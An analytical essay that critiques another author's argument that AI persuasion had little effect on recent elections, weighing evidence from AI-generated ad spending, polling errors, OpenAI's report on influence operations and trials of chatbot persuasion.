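Finding no sign that AI influenced an election can be strong evidence against a large effect but very weak evidence against a small one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that we start with even odds between an effect of a given size and no effect, and that we would never detect an effect that didn't exist. If we had a 90% chance of noticing a five-point shift in the national vote, finding nothing would cut the odds of such a shift to 0.1 to one. If we had a 5% chance of noticing a 0.3-point shift, finding nothing would leave the odds almost unchanged, at 0.95 to one.

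Tadepalli's main evidence is that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost badly, and polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. If the advertisements had caused a late swing, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted.

This is a poor test of the chatbot trials' findings, because an advertisement made with AI can't answer a viewer's objections or supply dozens of facts on request, which seem to be a chatbot's main strengths. Comparing election results with polls also detects only persuasion that the polls missed. If AI had won voters over during the summer, the autumn polls would already have counted them. Republicans might also have lost by more without the advertisements. Polling errors of four points would hide the 0.4-point shift in the most favourable column of the texting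 table, or a one-point change like the one Kalla measured.

The evidence from foreign influence operations is more relevant, since these use models to write as ordinary people. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report scored above two on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Several had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts, apparently because nobody else was replying. This supports the view that getting attention is the main obstacle. But OpenAI can report only the operations it detects, and successful ones may be better hidden. The report also dates from 2024, and models have become much more persuasive since then.

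Tadepalli adds that the bots visible on social media don't seem to change anyone's mind. But a successful bot would pass as a person, so the bots people recognize are a biased sample.

Tadepalli suggests that the gap arises partly because people who volunteer for experiments may not hold their beliefs very strongly. This is also doubtful. Panel members usually sign up for the fee, and in the British trials software chose the issue they discussed, so their willingness to take part is weak evidence of how firmly they held a view on it. The other part of the explanation, that participants give the model their attention from the start, is better supported.

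Many people had access to good models in 2026, and no large election swing caused by them is apparent. This is evidence against the idea that anyone with such a model can easily swing an election. It is much weaker evidence against smaller effects, or against effects that might appear if more campaigns adopted the technology, since only a minority seem to have used chatbots to talk to voters. Wider use might not make the influence easier to see. If both parties used equally good chatbots, their gains could cancel out in the result even though many voters had changed their minds. Only a trial that withheld the messages from some voters at random would detect the influence.
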